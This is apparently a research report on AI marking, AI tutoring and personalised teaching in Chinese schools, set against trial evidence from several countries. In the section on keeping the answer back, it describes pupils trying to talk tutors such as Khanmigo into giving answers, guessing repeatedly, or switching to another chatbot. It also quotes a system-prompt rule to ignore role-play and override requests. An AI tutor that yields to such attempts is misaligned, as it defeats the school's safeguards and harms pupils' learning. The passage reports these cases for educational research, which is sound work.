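Yang Yong, a primary school teacher in Chongqing, warns in *教师专业能力不能被“减负”* (2026), a commentary for 中国教育报, that some pupils already use stock sentence patterns and pile up ornate words to get a higher machine score, and avoid saying anything personal. Yang gives no figures, but if ornate writing earns marks, pupils do have an incentive to produce it, at least where they see the score and can resubmit the essay.

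Pupils were writing formulaic essays long before AI marking. In October 2026 a letter by a 13-year-old Chinese girl, Si Zhiyuan, to her cousin drew attention after it won gold in an international letter-writing competition for young people. In *今天，孩子们该如何写作文？* (光明日报, 2026), experts said the letter stood out from the false, empty and formulaic writing of many pupils. Chen Jinhua, a teacher of Chinese in Beijing, praised it for using no ornate phrases and describing only things the girl had touched and remembered, such as a warm egg in her palm. It would be worth testing how the six products mark the letter.

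A school could test whether AI marking makes the old problem worse by giving half its classes AI comments with a score and the other half the same comments without one. If essays in the classes that saw scores became more alike over a year, the score would be the likely cause. Hiding the score costs nothing, so a school that shares Yang's worry could do it without waiting for the result.

### The duty to mark under "double reduction"

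China's main rules on homework date from July 2021, before the current AI tools. That month, the general offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council issued the "double reduction" (双减) policy to reduce homework and private tutoring for pupils in grades one to nine. Schools may not set written work to be done at home in grades one and two. Written homework should take no more than 60 minutes a day on average in grades three to six, and no more than 90 in junior secondary school.

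Under the policy, teachers must also mark homework carefully, give prompt feedback and go over more of it with pupils face to face. They may not have pupils mark their own work or ask parents to check or mark it. A homework notice that the Ministry of Education had issued that April requires teachers to mark everything they set (全批全改). It also encourages schools to use information technology to analyse and diagnose homework if they have the means.

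The 2021 rules probably do not forbid AI marking, although read literally they leave little room for it, since they make marking the teacher's job and mention technology only for analysis. The only people they forbid teachers to pass marking to are pupils and parents. The aim was apparently to stop schools from shifting their work onto families, which AI marking does not do. Article 7, which promotes AI marking, would also make little sense if the 2021 rules forbade it.

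For dictations and multiple-choice questions, machine marking with some checking by the teacher probably satisfies the rules. Returning an essay with a machine report that no teacher has read does not satisfy them, because the teacher has not marked the essay at all. Using that report as the final evaluation also breaks the teacher guidance.

English teachers at Putian No. 2 Experimental Primary School in Fujian mark homework in a way that satisfies even a strict reading. The machine first finds spelling and grammar mistakes, and the teachers then add handwritten comments. 中国教育报 describes one pupil who wrote, "I want build a robot that can help my grandma water the flowers." The machine marked the grammar and suggested a correction. The teacher wrote that the girl's grandmother would be proud of her, and that with a "to" next time both the sentence and the thought would deserve full marks.

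The teacher's comment contains the same correction as the machine's, so the machine saved the teacher almost no work on this sentence. It saves more on a page with fifteen mistakes. The teacher also responded to what the girl had said, and young pupils seem to notice the difference. Yu Xiaoqian, who leads the Chinese teachers at a primary school in Jiaxing, told 潮新闻 that sixth-graders put up with the AI's formulaic comments, but fourth-graders found them dull and didn't much want to read them. Pupils also need help acting on the AI's comments. When it advised them to describe in detail how a mother cared for her sick child, they added only that she gave the child medicine. They did more only after a teacher showed them examples.

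Bindong Primary School in Xiamen controls its marking software more tightly. Liang (梁, 2026) reports that teachers set the software's marking rules in detail, pupils revise their essays using its printed comments, and a teacher then checks every essay again. The school has switched off the functions that would polish or expand a pupil's text.

Machine marking may also weaken the policy's main aim. When every extra page of exercises took up part of the teacher's evening, teachers had a good reason to set less. A marking machine removes that reason and leaves only the 60- and 90-minute limits, which are hard to check because pupils work at different speeds. Machines are also best at marking mechanical and repetitive homework, which the policy opposes.

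### Do teachers who stop marking lose the skill of diagnosis?

Yang's commentary is mainly about teachers. The argument has four premises:

1. Judging an essay takes professional skill and not just an eye for mistakes. A plain sentence may contain a child's own observation, and a muddled paragraph may be an attempt at a thought the child can't yet express.
2. Teachers develop and keep this skill by reading many essays closely and writing comments on them. Reading a whole class's essays together also shows them what they have taught badly.
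3. Teachers who rely on machine reports stop reading closely and only forward the reports or check them briefly.
4. The machine does not make up for the loss, because it favours what it can measure and overlooks individual experience.

Yang concludes that teachers will gradually lose the ability to see what is good in an essay and what is weak in its thinking. If so, schools that use machine marking to reduce teachers' workload would remove professional practice along with the tedious work.

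The obvious reply is that teachers hand over only routine checking. Repeatedly circling the same wrong character does not make teachers better readers, and they may read more attentively when that checking is done for them. Yang accepts much of this, and would leave spelling, basic grammar and class statistics to AI while reserving the judgement of ideas, feelings and originality for the teacher. The disagreement is therefore about the third premise, and whether teachers who receive a finished report will still read the essay.

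The Zhejiang teachers' accounts support the reply. One wrote online that AI marking saves time but not thought, because teachers now have to think more before marking begins. Qiu has to decide what an essay on feelings should contain before she can instruct the system. Huang added a criterion on detailed description because she had noticed her class wrote too few details. Both are using the skill that Yang fears will be lost. But they are experienced enough to know what to ask for, and teachers who describe their methods to a reporter are unlikely to be the ones who forward reports unread.

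Routine checking is also harder to separate from diagnosis than the reply implies. Yang points out that shared grammar mistakes can reveal gaps in how a teacher has taught words and sentences. The machine can count those mistakes, but a teacher who sees only the count may miss that they all occur where pupils were trying something difficult. A report in several colours, with the good phrases already highlighted, also influences what the teacher notices when reading the essay. A teacher could avoid this by reading the essay before opening the report, but this would save less time.

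As with lesson preparation, the Chinese reports cite no study that followed teachers' skill over time. A school district could run one fairly cheaply. Every term, teachers would read ten unmarked essays and say what each pupil should work on next. Experienced colleagues would judge the answers without knowing which teachers used AI to mark. If the teachers who used it fell behind the others over two or three years, Yang would be right. The effect would probably appear first among new teachers, who have not yet built the skill, which is why Yang wants teacher training to keep including marking on paper.

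Yang adds that some schools include the use of AI tools in their digital assessments. Like Gansu's coverage target, this rewards a teacher who forwards reports without reading them as much as one who reads every essay.

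## Answering questions and tutoring after class

Article 7 promotes "question answering" and "tutoring" as well as marking. The Chinese Ministry of Education and its partner agencies define neither term, but answering gives a pupil a solution or an explanation, while tutoring leads the pupil to produce one. The same chatbot can do either, and pupils who only get answers from it tend to do worse once they have to work without it.

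### One problem, two kinds of help

In an experiment at a Turkish high school, one practice problem asked for the equation of the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A chatbot that simply solves the problem would rearrange the given equation as y = (2/3)x + 5/3 to get the slope, 2/3. Parallel lines have the same slope, so the new line is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), or 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. A pupil can copy this out in under a minute, though a careful pupil might also learn the method from it, as from a worked example in a textbook.

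A tutor starts from what the pupil has already done. The table is based on notes that teachers wrote for the experiment's tutoring system. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, includes the full notes.

| Where the pupil is | What the tutor does |
|---|---|
| Has not started | Asks what the pupil knows about the slopes of parallel lines |
| Thinks the slope is 2 | Points out that the equation is not yet in the form y = mx + b, where m is the slope |
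| Knows the slope but cannot write the equation | Asks what a person needs to know to write the equation of a line |
| Has reached 2x − 3y + c = 0 | Confirms the form and leaves the pupil to find c |

In the last case, the pupil puts the point into the equation, gets −4 − 9 + c = 0 and finds that c is 13.

A direct answer can help a pupil who has already tried the problem. Mo Ziqing, a sixth-grader in Shenyang, told Xinhua that she mainly does the work herself and uses Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, to check and correct her mistakes. But Doubao will give the same solution to a classmate who hasn't tried the problem.

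### Keeping the answer back

Developers train general chatbots to be helpful, which usually means answering the question. A tutoring system therefore needs a safeguard against giving away the solution. The simplest is a system prompt, which contains instructions that the language model receives before the conversation and the pupil does not see. The Turkish prompt told the model to ask for the pupil's work first, to start by giving as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution.

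Stored solutions also keep the AI from leading pupils to wrong answers. When the researchers asked GPT-4, the model in the experiment, to solve the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Teachers therefore added the correct solution and a list of common mistakes to the prompt. Current models would rarely fail on such problems, but the list still helps them recognise where a pupil has gone wrong.

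Some systems also limit how often pupils can get hints. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes NUMI, a maths platform for American middle schools. When a pupil presses its "Help me get started" button, NUMI shows a question with two options, the right first step and a plausible misconception. For the line problem, the options might be to rearrange the equation or to take the 2 in front of x as the slope. The button then disappears until the pupil has attempted two more questions.

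The last safeguard is to check each message before the pupil sees it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial in which human tutors read everything that Google's LearnLM model drafted. They approved 76.4% of the messages with at most two characters changed. A program could do a cruder check by searching each draft for the stored answer. It would catch "c = 13" but might miss y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which the pupil would only have to expand and rearrange.

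Pupils can get round these safeguards. Chalkbeat reports that many American pupils tried to persuade Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the learning website Khan Academy, to give them the correct answers. The Turkish prompt instructed the model to ignore requests to role-play or to override its instructions. But the model had to tell pupils whether an answer was right, so a pupil who had reached 2x − 3y + c = 0 could keep guessing values of c until one was right. To discourage this, the prompt instructed the model to ask for an explanation whenever a pupil produced the answer without guidance.

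The easiest way for pupils to avoid the safeguards in a school's AI tutor is to use another chatbot. A pupil with Doubao at home can photograph an exercise and ask for the solution. In the Turkish classrooms, pupils could open only the tutoring program on their laptops, and a teacher and another member of staff watched for pupils using other websites. The experiment therefore tested safeguards on pupils who had no access to another chatbot.

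### The Turkish experiment

In autumn 2023, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned whole classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11, to one of three conditions. "GPT Base" was a chat window much like ChatGPT, with the current problem already entered. "GPT Tutor" added instructions, solutions and common mistakes. The control classes had only their textbook and notes.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised with or without AI, and they then took an exam without any help. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades. The AI groups' scores in the table are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI.

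| Condition | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its users' exam scores were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

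Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base did harm because pupils copied its answers, rather than because its mistakes misled them. The most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer. Pupils did not do noticeably worse on exam problems when GPT-4, the model behind GPT Base, had often reasoned wrongly about the matching practice problem. Its arithmetic slips also lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors, although pupils should have found the slips easier to spot. GPT-4 is now an old model, but greater accuracy alone does not solve this problem, because copying is more attractive when a model is nearly always right.

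The pupils did not notice the effect. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. A school therefore can't find out whether such a tool works by asking its pupils.

It is less clear why GPT Tutor did not improve exam scores. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that pupils may have lost interest once they realised it would not give them answers. The conversation records do not fit this explanation well, because pupils sent GPT Tutor more messages per problem than GPT Base and spent 13% more time with it. Perhaps the hints supplied ideas that pupils had to find on their own in the exam. For example, a tutor that asks about the slopes of parallel lines gives away the main idea of the problem.

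### What later trials found

The NUMI trial was a stricter comparison because pupils without the AI tutor had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions as those with it. In March 2026, more than 6,000 pupils in 20 schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, used the platform for one maths lesson. Pupils with the tutor attempted fewer questions but needed fewer attempts to recover from a mistake.

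Half the pupils also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. This makes copying less useful, because the pupil still has to solve the next question. Under this rule, pupils with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the first type of exercise they had practised, though the difference was only marginally significant. Without AI, the rule raised the share of pupils who got three in a row by 28.7 percentage points but did not improve scores on the later test. A vendor's figures for pupils who have "mastered" a topic may therefore be a poor measure of what they remember.

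Pupils also have to be willing to use a tutor that withholds answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of Khan Academy with Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, much as they do with Khan Academy alone. Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil consulted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) found even less interest in an AI reading tutor among younger children. Nearly half of those left to use it on their own never did, although their schools had set time aside.

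Two British trials had better results. In the LearnLM trial, 165 pupils in five secondary schools chatted with either a human tutor or the supervised AI. The AI group later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for the group with human tutors. A person had approved every AI message, so this is evidence for AI working with a tutor rather than AI alone.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested a platform called Medly with pupils preparing for GCSE science, the exams that English pupils usually take at 16. The Medly group scored 13.95 marks on the final test, compared with 11.39 for the group that revised as usual, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test also took the final one, and the comparison group lost more pupils than the Medly group. If the pupils who left the comparison group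 were mostly its stronger ones, the trial overstates Medly's benefit.

Some results for university students are favourable too. In the main experiment of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, undergraduates who could use AI while studying scored about 0.21 standard deviations higher on an unaided test a week later than those who could not, though their lead had been larger straight after the study session. In a Harvard physics course, a purpose-built AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes, according to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026). These students are older and probably more motivated than schoolchildren.

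Other recent experiments had results similar to the Turkish one. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises three experiments in which AI help improved performance in maths and reading but reduced persistence and scores on later tasks without AI. Together, the trials suggest that unrestricted answers can do real harm to school pupils and that safeguards mostly prevent it. They give less reason to expect large gains from the safeguards.

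### What happened in one Chinese county

There seems to be no completed randomised trial of a conversational AI tutor in Chinese schools. *Putting AI to the Test* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial with rural primary pupils, but its software personalised practice and was not a chatbot. Two registered trials come closer. *AI, Home Tutoring, and Primary School Students' Academic Performance* (2025), led from Peking University and listed as in development, is designed to test AI homework help and parental guidance in three counties of Shaanxi. *Learning with Machines* (2026), listed as ongoing, is a trial of a structured learning tool in rural middle schools, run by researchers at Georgia State and Fudan universities.

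*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence on what Chinese pupils do with AI at home. It covers 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. By June 2025, about 80% of them used generative AI, most often Doubao or DeepSeek. The paper compares how pupils' results changed after they started using AI with the results of pupils who never used it.

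Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. For pupils who had used AI for two years or more, scores fell by 24% in the senior high school entrance exam and by 18% in the university entrance exam.

About 81% of pupils who had used AI for more than five months finished their homework faster than even the fastest pupils without it. They got high homework marks but low exam marks, which is consistent with AI doing their homework. AI users who spent as long on homework as pupils without AI got similar exam scores. This doesn't prove that spending more time would have raised the other AI users' scores, since those who spent longer may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI.

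The study was not a randomised trial, and pupils reported when they had started using AI from memory or from their account details. Losing interest in school might lead a pupil both to take up AI and to do worse in exams. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users and non-users had almost identical results beforehand, and that only five non-users' results fell as much as the average user's.

The direction of the effect is credible, but its size is harder to accept and needs confirmation from another county. Maths scores fell by 22%, close to the 17% in Turkey, but this amounts to 0.84 standard deviations, about four times the Turkish figure. Months of copying should do more damage than a single session, but the time saved on homework was only 5% to 6% of the pupils' weekly study time. The researchers suggest that homework is an unusually effective way to learn and that the same pupils probably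 had AI do other schoolwork too.

The findings also create a problem for the rest of Article 7. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores. Automated marking would record these pupils as having understood the topic, and a learning-situation analysis based on those marks would direct help to other pupils. Schools can guard against this by including the results of short, device-free class tests in the analysis.

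### The 2025 guide and its age limits

The Chinese Ministry of Education's May 2025 guide on generative AI sets different limits for each stage of schooling.

| Stage | What the guide allows |
|---|---|
| Primary school | Pupils may not use open-ended content generation independently; teachers may use it as a classroom aid |
| Middle school, grades 7–9 | Pupils may explore the logic of generated content "to a moderate extent" |
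| High school, grades 10–12 | Pupils may do exploratory learning that involves the principles of the technology |

The ministry released its guide on using AI together with another on AI as a school subject, according to People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025). In the plan, the agencies promise to keep improving the guide on AI as a subject but do not mention the one on using AI.

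The primary-school rule depends on two terms, "open-ended" and "independently", that the committee did not define. Doubao is clearly open-ended because it will write about almost anything, but a tutor that has a stored solution and discusses only the line problem arguably is not. "Independently" might mean without an adult in the room or without a teacher's instructions. Mo is in primary school, so if she uses Doubao alone at home, she breaks the rule on either reading. Xinhua presents her as a sensible user and does not mention whether an adult is with her.

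Her case shows the drawback of an age limit, because she attempts the problem before asking AI for help, as teachers want pupils to do. An older pupil who has Doubao do the whole exercise is more likely to learn nothing, but the committee only tells such pupils to "avoid simply copying". An age limit is easier to explain to parents, though, and young children may be less able to question a confident answer. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, warned at a forum in Guangzhou that AI should not act like an oracle for younger learners, according to Xinhua's *Int'l experts explore teachers' evolving role as AI reshapes education* (2026).

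The county study gives limited support to stricter rules for younger pupils. Monthly exam scores fell by 24% among AI users in grades 7 to 9 and by 17% in grades 10 to 12. But teachers said the older pupils had more supervised work and less freedom to use AI, so supervision may explain the difference better than age. The study did not include primary schools.

For teachers, the guide conflicts more directly with Article 7. The committee forbids them to use AI directly to answer pupils' questions, whereas the agencies want to promote AI question answering. The two positions are compatible if the ban covers only teachers who pass a pupil's question to a chatbot and send back the reply, since pupils could then still consult a system the school had approved. The guide also recommends AI "digital teachers" that answer questions in regions short of teachers, as long as they flag complex issues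 for a person, so the committee can't have meant to forbid all automatic answers.

If "directly" means without review, however, a teacher must approve every answer. The LearnLM trial worked this way, but a teacher with 45 pupils could hardly do it every evening. Schools may have reason enough to follow the plan where it conflicts with the guide, because the plan is more recent and comes from the ministry itself. They would still lack a clear rule on who must check the answers.

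After-class tutoring fits the guide better when AI informs the teacher. In the committee's example, AI sets homework at different levels, marks it and reports what pupils have not understood, and the teacher then gives individual guidance. Elsewhere the committee recommends AI "study partners" that diagnose a pupil's mistakes and suggest exercises. It sets no age limit for them, so a primary school has to decide for itself whether a study partner counts as open-ended.

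At home, the limits depend on parents, whom the committee asks to supervise their children's use of AI. A primary school could offer AI tutoring more safely in an after-school homework session, with a teacher in the room, no phones and an AI tutor limited to the set exercises. This would satisfy most readings of the guide and resemble the conditions in which GPT Tutor avoided harm. Pupils could still ask Doubao once they got home, so the school would have to keep some exercises for the session.

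## Personalised teaching in large classes

Unlike a private tutor, who can fit every part of a lesson to one child, a teacher with 45 pupils, one textbook and one exam date has to choose which parts to vary. Schools use the term "personalised teaching" for quite different changes to ordinary lessons. The table shows five of these changes in a unit on adding fractions.

| What varies | Example |
|---|---|
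| Pace | One pupil spends three lessons on common denominators, another spends one |
| Difficulty | One pupil adds 1/2 and 1/4, another adds 5/6 and 3/8 |
| Content | One pupil practises with recipes, another with the lengths of musical notes |
| Feedback | One pupil gets a hint about denominators, another a reminder to check the subtraction |
| Goals | One pupil has to add any two fractions by the end of term, another only those with the same denominator |

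Feedback is the easiest to vary, because the whole class can do the same exercise and get different comments. Pace is harder, since a pupil who needs three lessons on a topic misses the start of the next one unless the school finds extra time. Changing the goals has the most serious consequences. Pupils in the same city usually take the same entrance exam for senior high school, so a school that lowers one pupil's goal also limits where that pupil can go next. The plan, from the Chinese Ministry of Education and its partner agencies, does not distinguish between these changes, so the individual learning paths it calls for could involve any of the five.

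### Teaching according to aptitude

Chinese officials and journalists often connect personalised teaching with 因材施教, or "teaching according to aptitude", an ideal that goes back to Confucius. In the *Analects*, two pupils ask whether they should act at once on what they have learned. Confucius tells Zilu to consult his father and elder brothers first, but tells Ran You to go ahead. He explains to a puzzled third pupil that Ran You holds back and needs a push, while Zilu rushes in and needs restraint.

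The ideal of personalised teaching is still part of official policy. The Beijing education authority's 2024 plan for reforming the school curriculum calls for schools both to serve all pupils and to teach according to aptitude. The national plan's preamble likewise calls for unity between "education at scale" and "individualized cultivation". Vice minister Wang Jiayi told Xinhua that future education would replace the one-size-fits-all model with individual learning pathways.

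In June 2026, a Xinhua video report said that AI was making personalised teaching a reality in Zhongguancun, the technology hub in Beijing's Haidian district. Pupils with weak foundations do consolidation questions, stronger ones do extension questions, and "one pupil, one plan" (一生一案) has become normal. But two sets of questions only divide pupils into two groups, which teachers could do long before AI. Elsewhere in Haidian, maths teachers at Beijing No. 20 High School also use AI diagnosis to teach in tiers, according to *从“海淀样本”看AI如何助力基础教育进化* (Beijing Daily 北京日报, 2026).

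Even tiered teaching is hard to sustain. De Barros and Ganimian (2021), in *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning*, note that differentiated teaching has improved learning where teachers carried it out as intended, but teachers have been reluctant to use it in their regular lessons. They suspect that it competes with ambitious curricula and preparation for high-stakes exams. AI can reduce the work of writing three versions of an exercise, but all students still take the same exam.

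What a pupil already knows is a much better guide for personalised teaching than the pupil's "learning style", and easier to test. Some accounts link the old ideal to learning styles, the idea that some pupils learn best by seeing and others by listening. Sun and Chen (2026), in a paper that lists the language model DeepSeek V3.2 as its first author, describe adaptive systems as a way to achieve the ideal by identifying these styles. They are a poor basis for personalised teaching, because experiments have given little support to the claim that pupils learn more when the teaching matches their style.

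### How a system models one pupil

A system can't observe knowledge directly and has to infer it from answers. A standard method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994. For each skill, the system stores the probability *p* that the pupil has learned it, and updates *p* after every answer. It needs three other numbers:

- *s*, the slip rate: how often a pupil who knows the skill still answers wrongly
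- *g*, the guess rate: how often a pupil who doesn't know it still answers correctly
- *t*, the learning rate: the chance that a pupil who didn't know the skill learns it from this question

The update has two steps. The first uses Bayes' rule to revise *p* in the light of the answer:

After a correct answer: *q* = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

After a wrong answer: *q* = *ps* ÷ [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

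The second step allows for learning from the question itself:

New *p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*t*

Suppose *p* is 0.4, the slip rate 0.1, the guess rate 0.2 and the learning rate 0.1. Of 100 pupils like this one, 40 would know the skill, of whom 36 would answer correctly and 4 would slip. Of the other 60, 12 would guess correctly and 48 would answer wrongly. Pupils who know the skill would therefore give 36 of the 48 correct answers, so *q* after a correct answer is 36/48, or 0.75. Adding a tenth of the remaining 0.25 gives a new *p* of 0.775. After a wrong answer, *q* is 4/52, or about 0.077, and the new *p* is about 0.17.

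A second correct answer would raise the estimate from 0.775 to about 0.95, and a third to 0.99. The system might then move the pupil on to the next skill. If the first answer was wrong, three correct answers in a row would raise the estimate from 0.17 to 0.53, then 0.85, then 0.97.

The result depends heavily on the guess rate. If pupils get answers from a chatbot at home, those who don't know the skill might answer correctly 90% of the time, as often as those who do. A correct answer then doesn't show whether a pupil knows the skill. With a guess rate of 0.9, *q* stays at 0.4, and *p* rises to 0.46 only because the formula assumes that the pupil learned something. A system that still assumes a guess rate of 0.2 would report 0.775. Copied homework, which was common in the county study, could therefore mislead a personalised system as well as a marking machine.

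The standard method also treats a skill as either learned or not, and assumes that pupils never forget. *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026) still uses this method to track mastery while adapting reading material to simulated pupils. Adaptation raised their accuracy in computer science from 83.4% to 86.5%, but made no clear difference in chemistry or biology.

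Right-or-wrong answers alone often give too little information to judge a pupil's progress. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, found that pupils learning to program rarely solved a problem at the first attempt, often because of a typing error. Under Bayesian knowledge tracing, these pupils would have appeared never to learn anything. The researchers therefore described each pupil by three numbers: initial performance, the highest level the pupil could reach by solving every problem, and learning speed.

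To estimate these, a language model counts the pupil's serious attempts and rates the quality of the pupil's conversation with a chatbot. A pupil who asks what a variable means gives different evidence from one who types "Please tell me the answer". The program keeps many possible descriptions of the pupil, each with a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. It then simulates many sequences of problems and picks the one with the best predicted result. It sets only the first problem in that sequence, then repeats the process.

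### Two schools in Beijing and Tianjin

At Beijing No. 13, the AI agent that analyses pupils' work before a maths lesson also prepares different homework for them afterwards. The agent draws on error records and classroom performance. Liu Zihan, a teacher there, told Xinhua that meeting each pupil's needs used to be very difficult, but "now the system can give us an individual diagnostic profile for each student". The agent is one of several that the authorities in Xicheng District, working with universities and technology companies, have introduced in dozens of pilot schools.

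Judging by these reports, the school mainly varies difficulty and practice. Pupils at different levels get different sequences of questions but attend the same lesson, and nothing in the reports suggests that they have different goals. This is a sensible way to combine mass schooling with individual help, because a pupil whose profile is wrong gets one unsuitable worksheet rather than losing a place in a class.

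Xinhua does not explain how the agent builds a profile. It might use a statistical method like the one above, or a language model might read the records and write a summary. The teachers' review matters more in the second case, because a summary can be worded just as confidently when it is based on three answers as when it is based on three hundred. Participation data is also hard to interpret, since a pupil who seldom speaks may be lost, bored or shy, and each calls for different homework. The teacher can usually tell which it is, so the review is most useful where the agent has relied on behaviour rather than written answers.

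Jin Wenyang, the physics teacher in Tianjin, starts by analysing a single test. Jin has packaged the analysis as a "Skill", a set of instructions that an AI system can run again on new data. 光明日报 reports that each study plan lists the errors, their likely causes and suitable learning resources, and that a teacher reviews the plan before it is used.

A pupil calculating the speed of a car that covers 90 kilometres in 1.5 hours might multiply instead of dividing and write 135 km/h. The error is a fact, but any stated cause is a guess. The pupil may have the formula wrong, may have misread the question, or may not have noticed that 135 is impossible for a car that took more than an hour to cover 90 kilometres. Each cause calls for different practice. When reviewing the plan, the teacher should therefore spend most of the time on the stated causes, and could ask the pupil to explain the calculation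 when the cause is unclear.

The suggested study times can each be reasonable but add up to too much homework, and no single teacher can see the total. If six subject teachers each send a plan for 20 minutes of work, the pupil has two hours of it, which exceeds the 90-minute limit on written homework in junior secondary school. Someone, probably the class teacher, has to add up the suggested times across subjects.

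A good plan also helps only if the pupil uses it. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), from Tsinghua University, reports two five-week randomised trials in high-school physics that mainly examined how pupils used personalised AI feedback. The news reports give no results for the pupils in Beijing or Tianjin. Jin could get results by sending plans to half the pupils after one test and to the other half after the next, then comparing how many repeat the same errors.

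### Digital records and profiles

The plan makes descriptions of pupils more permanent by requiring schools to keep digital records (Article 6) and build pupil profiles through big data analysis (Article 12). The agencies do not explain the difference, but a record would ordinarily contain what happened, such as a mark of 62 in a test on 14 March, while a profile contains conclusions, such as "weak in algebra" or "interested in robots". A school can correct a wrong mark by checking the test paper, but a wrong conclusion is harder to correct because it may rest on hundreds of pieces of data and a formula the teacher has never seen.

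Other articles suggest how large the system could become. In Article 10, the agencies call for a data network that spans departments, regions and platforms, with updates from sources including pupils' devices. In Article 11, they promise "maps of students' knowledge, abilities, and competencies" as a public product that developers can build on. In Article 8, they want to explore evaluating pupils throughout their schooling, covering moral, physical, aesthetic and labour education as well as academic work.

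Educators told Xinhua that exchanging data between AI platforms remains difficult in some areas. If one company's system marks a pupil's homework and another's runs the quizzes, each company has only part of the evidence. Combining their data would improve the estimate of what the pupil knows, but would also carry one company's mistakes into the other's profile of the pupil. The agencies want to prevent leaks of private information, and data-protection law also applies. But a secure profile can still be wrong, and Articles 6 and 12 give pupils and parents no way to see or challenge one.

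### Trials in rural China

Most of the good evidence on learning software in China comes from rural primary schools and predates generative AI. In trials by Lai, Mo and colleagues in the early 2010s, two 40-minute software sessions a week raised maths scores by 0.12 to 0.18 standard deviations. The comparison pupils got no extra lessons, so the gain could have come from the software or from more time on maths.

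In *Isolating the “Tech” from EdTech*, Ma, Fairlie and colleagues (2024) set out to separate the effect of educational software from that of extra practice. They studied 4,024 boarding pupils in grades four to six in nine poor counties of Shaanxi, and randomly assigned 352 classes to one of three groups in the 2017–18 school year. The first group used maths software for 40 minutes every Sunday afternoon, the second spent the same time on exercises with the same content in paper workbooks, and the third had no extra sessions. Supervisors kept pupils on task but could not answer maths questions.

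On average, the software did not raise test scores significantly compared with workbooks or no extra sessions. Boys who used the software scored 0.10 standard deviations higher than boys without extra sessions, but not significantly higher than boys with workbooks. Pupils liked maths more with the software, which rewarded correct answers with virtual coins for buying outfits. The earlier trials of the same software had good results, but pupils used it for two sessions a week instead of one, which may explain part of the difference.

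All pupils in that trial worked on the same textbook chapter each week, so it tested the use of computers more than personalisation. A later trial tested personalisation directly by randomly assigning 8,647 pupils in 315 classes to software that adapted to them with AI, software that did not adapt, or other educational activities. The registration, *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech* (Loyalka, 2021), gives the same numbers and places the lessons between April and June 2021.

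*Putting AI to the Test* reports that the adaptive software did not significantly improve achievement, with estimates precise enough to rule out all but trivial gains. There was no significant gain on easy or hard test questions, or for pupils at different starting levels, and pupils in the middle third may even have done worse than with the ordinary software. Ten weeks is short, and the software was older than today's, but with some 2,800 pupils in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the result.

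In other trials, adaptive software has done well. In *When adaptive learning is effective learning*, eighth-graders in two Chinese provinces gained more in maths with Squirrel AI, one of the country's first adaptive systems, than with expert teachers in whole classes or small groups. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* reports higher maths and Hindi scores in Rajasthan after 18 months. But neither comparison shows that personalisation caused the gains, because such products, as De Barros and Ganimian note, usually combine several components.

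Ma, Fairlie and colleagues suggest why India and China might differ. Adaptation should help most where pupils are far behind the curriculum and very different from one another. Pupils in rural China are more often at grade level, rarely miss school and follow a standard curriculum at a regular pace, so most of them need much the same exercise next. The later trial partly contradicts this, since even the pupils with the weakest starting scores did not benefit. Those pupils may still have been closer to their classmates' level than weak pupils in Rajasthan are to theirs.

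### A newer trial in Taipei

The trial by Chung and colleagues is the best test so far of personalisation combined with generative AI, although it took place in Taiwan, which has its own school system. In the first half of 2025, pupils at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month course in the programming language Python. They all had the same lessons and chatbot, which avoided giving answers until they had made a real effort. Half solved the practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while software chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

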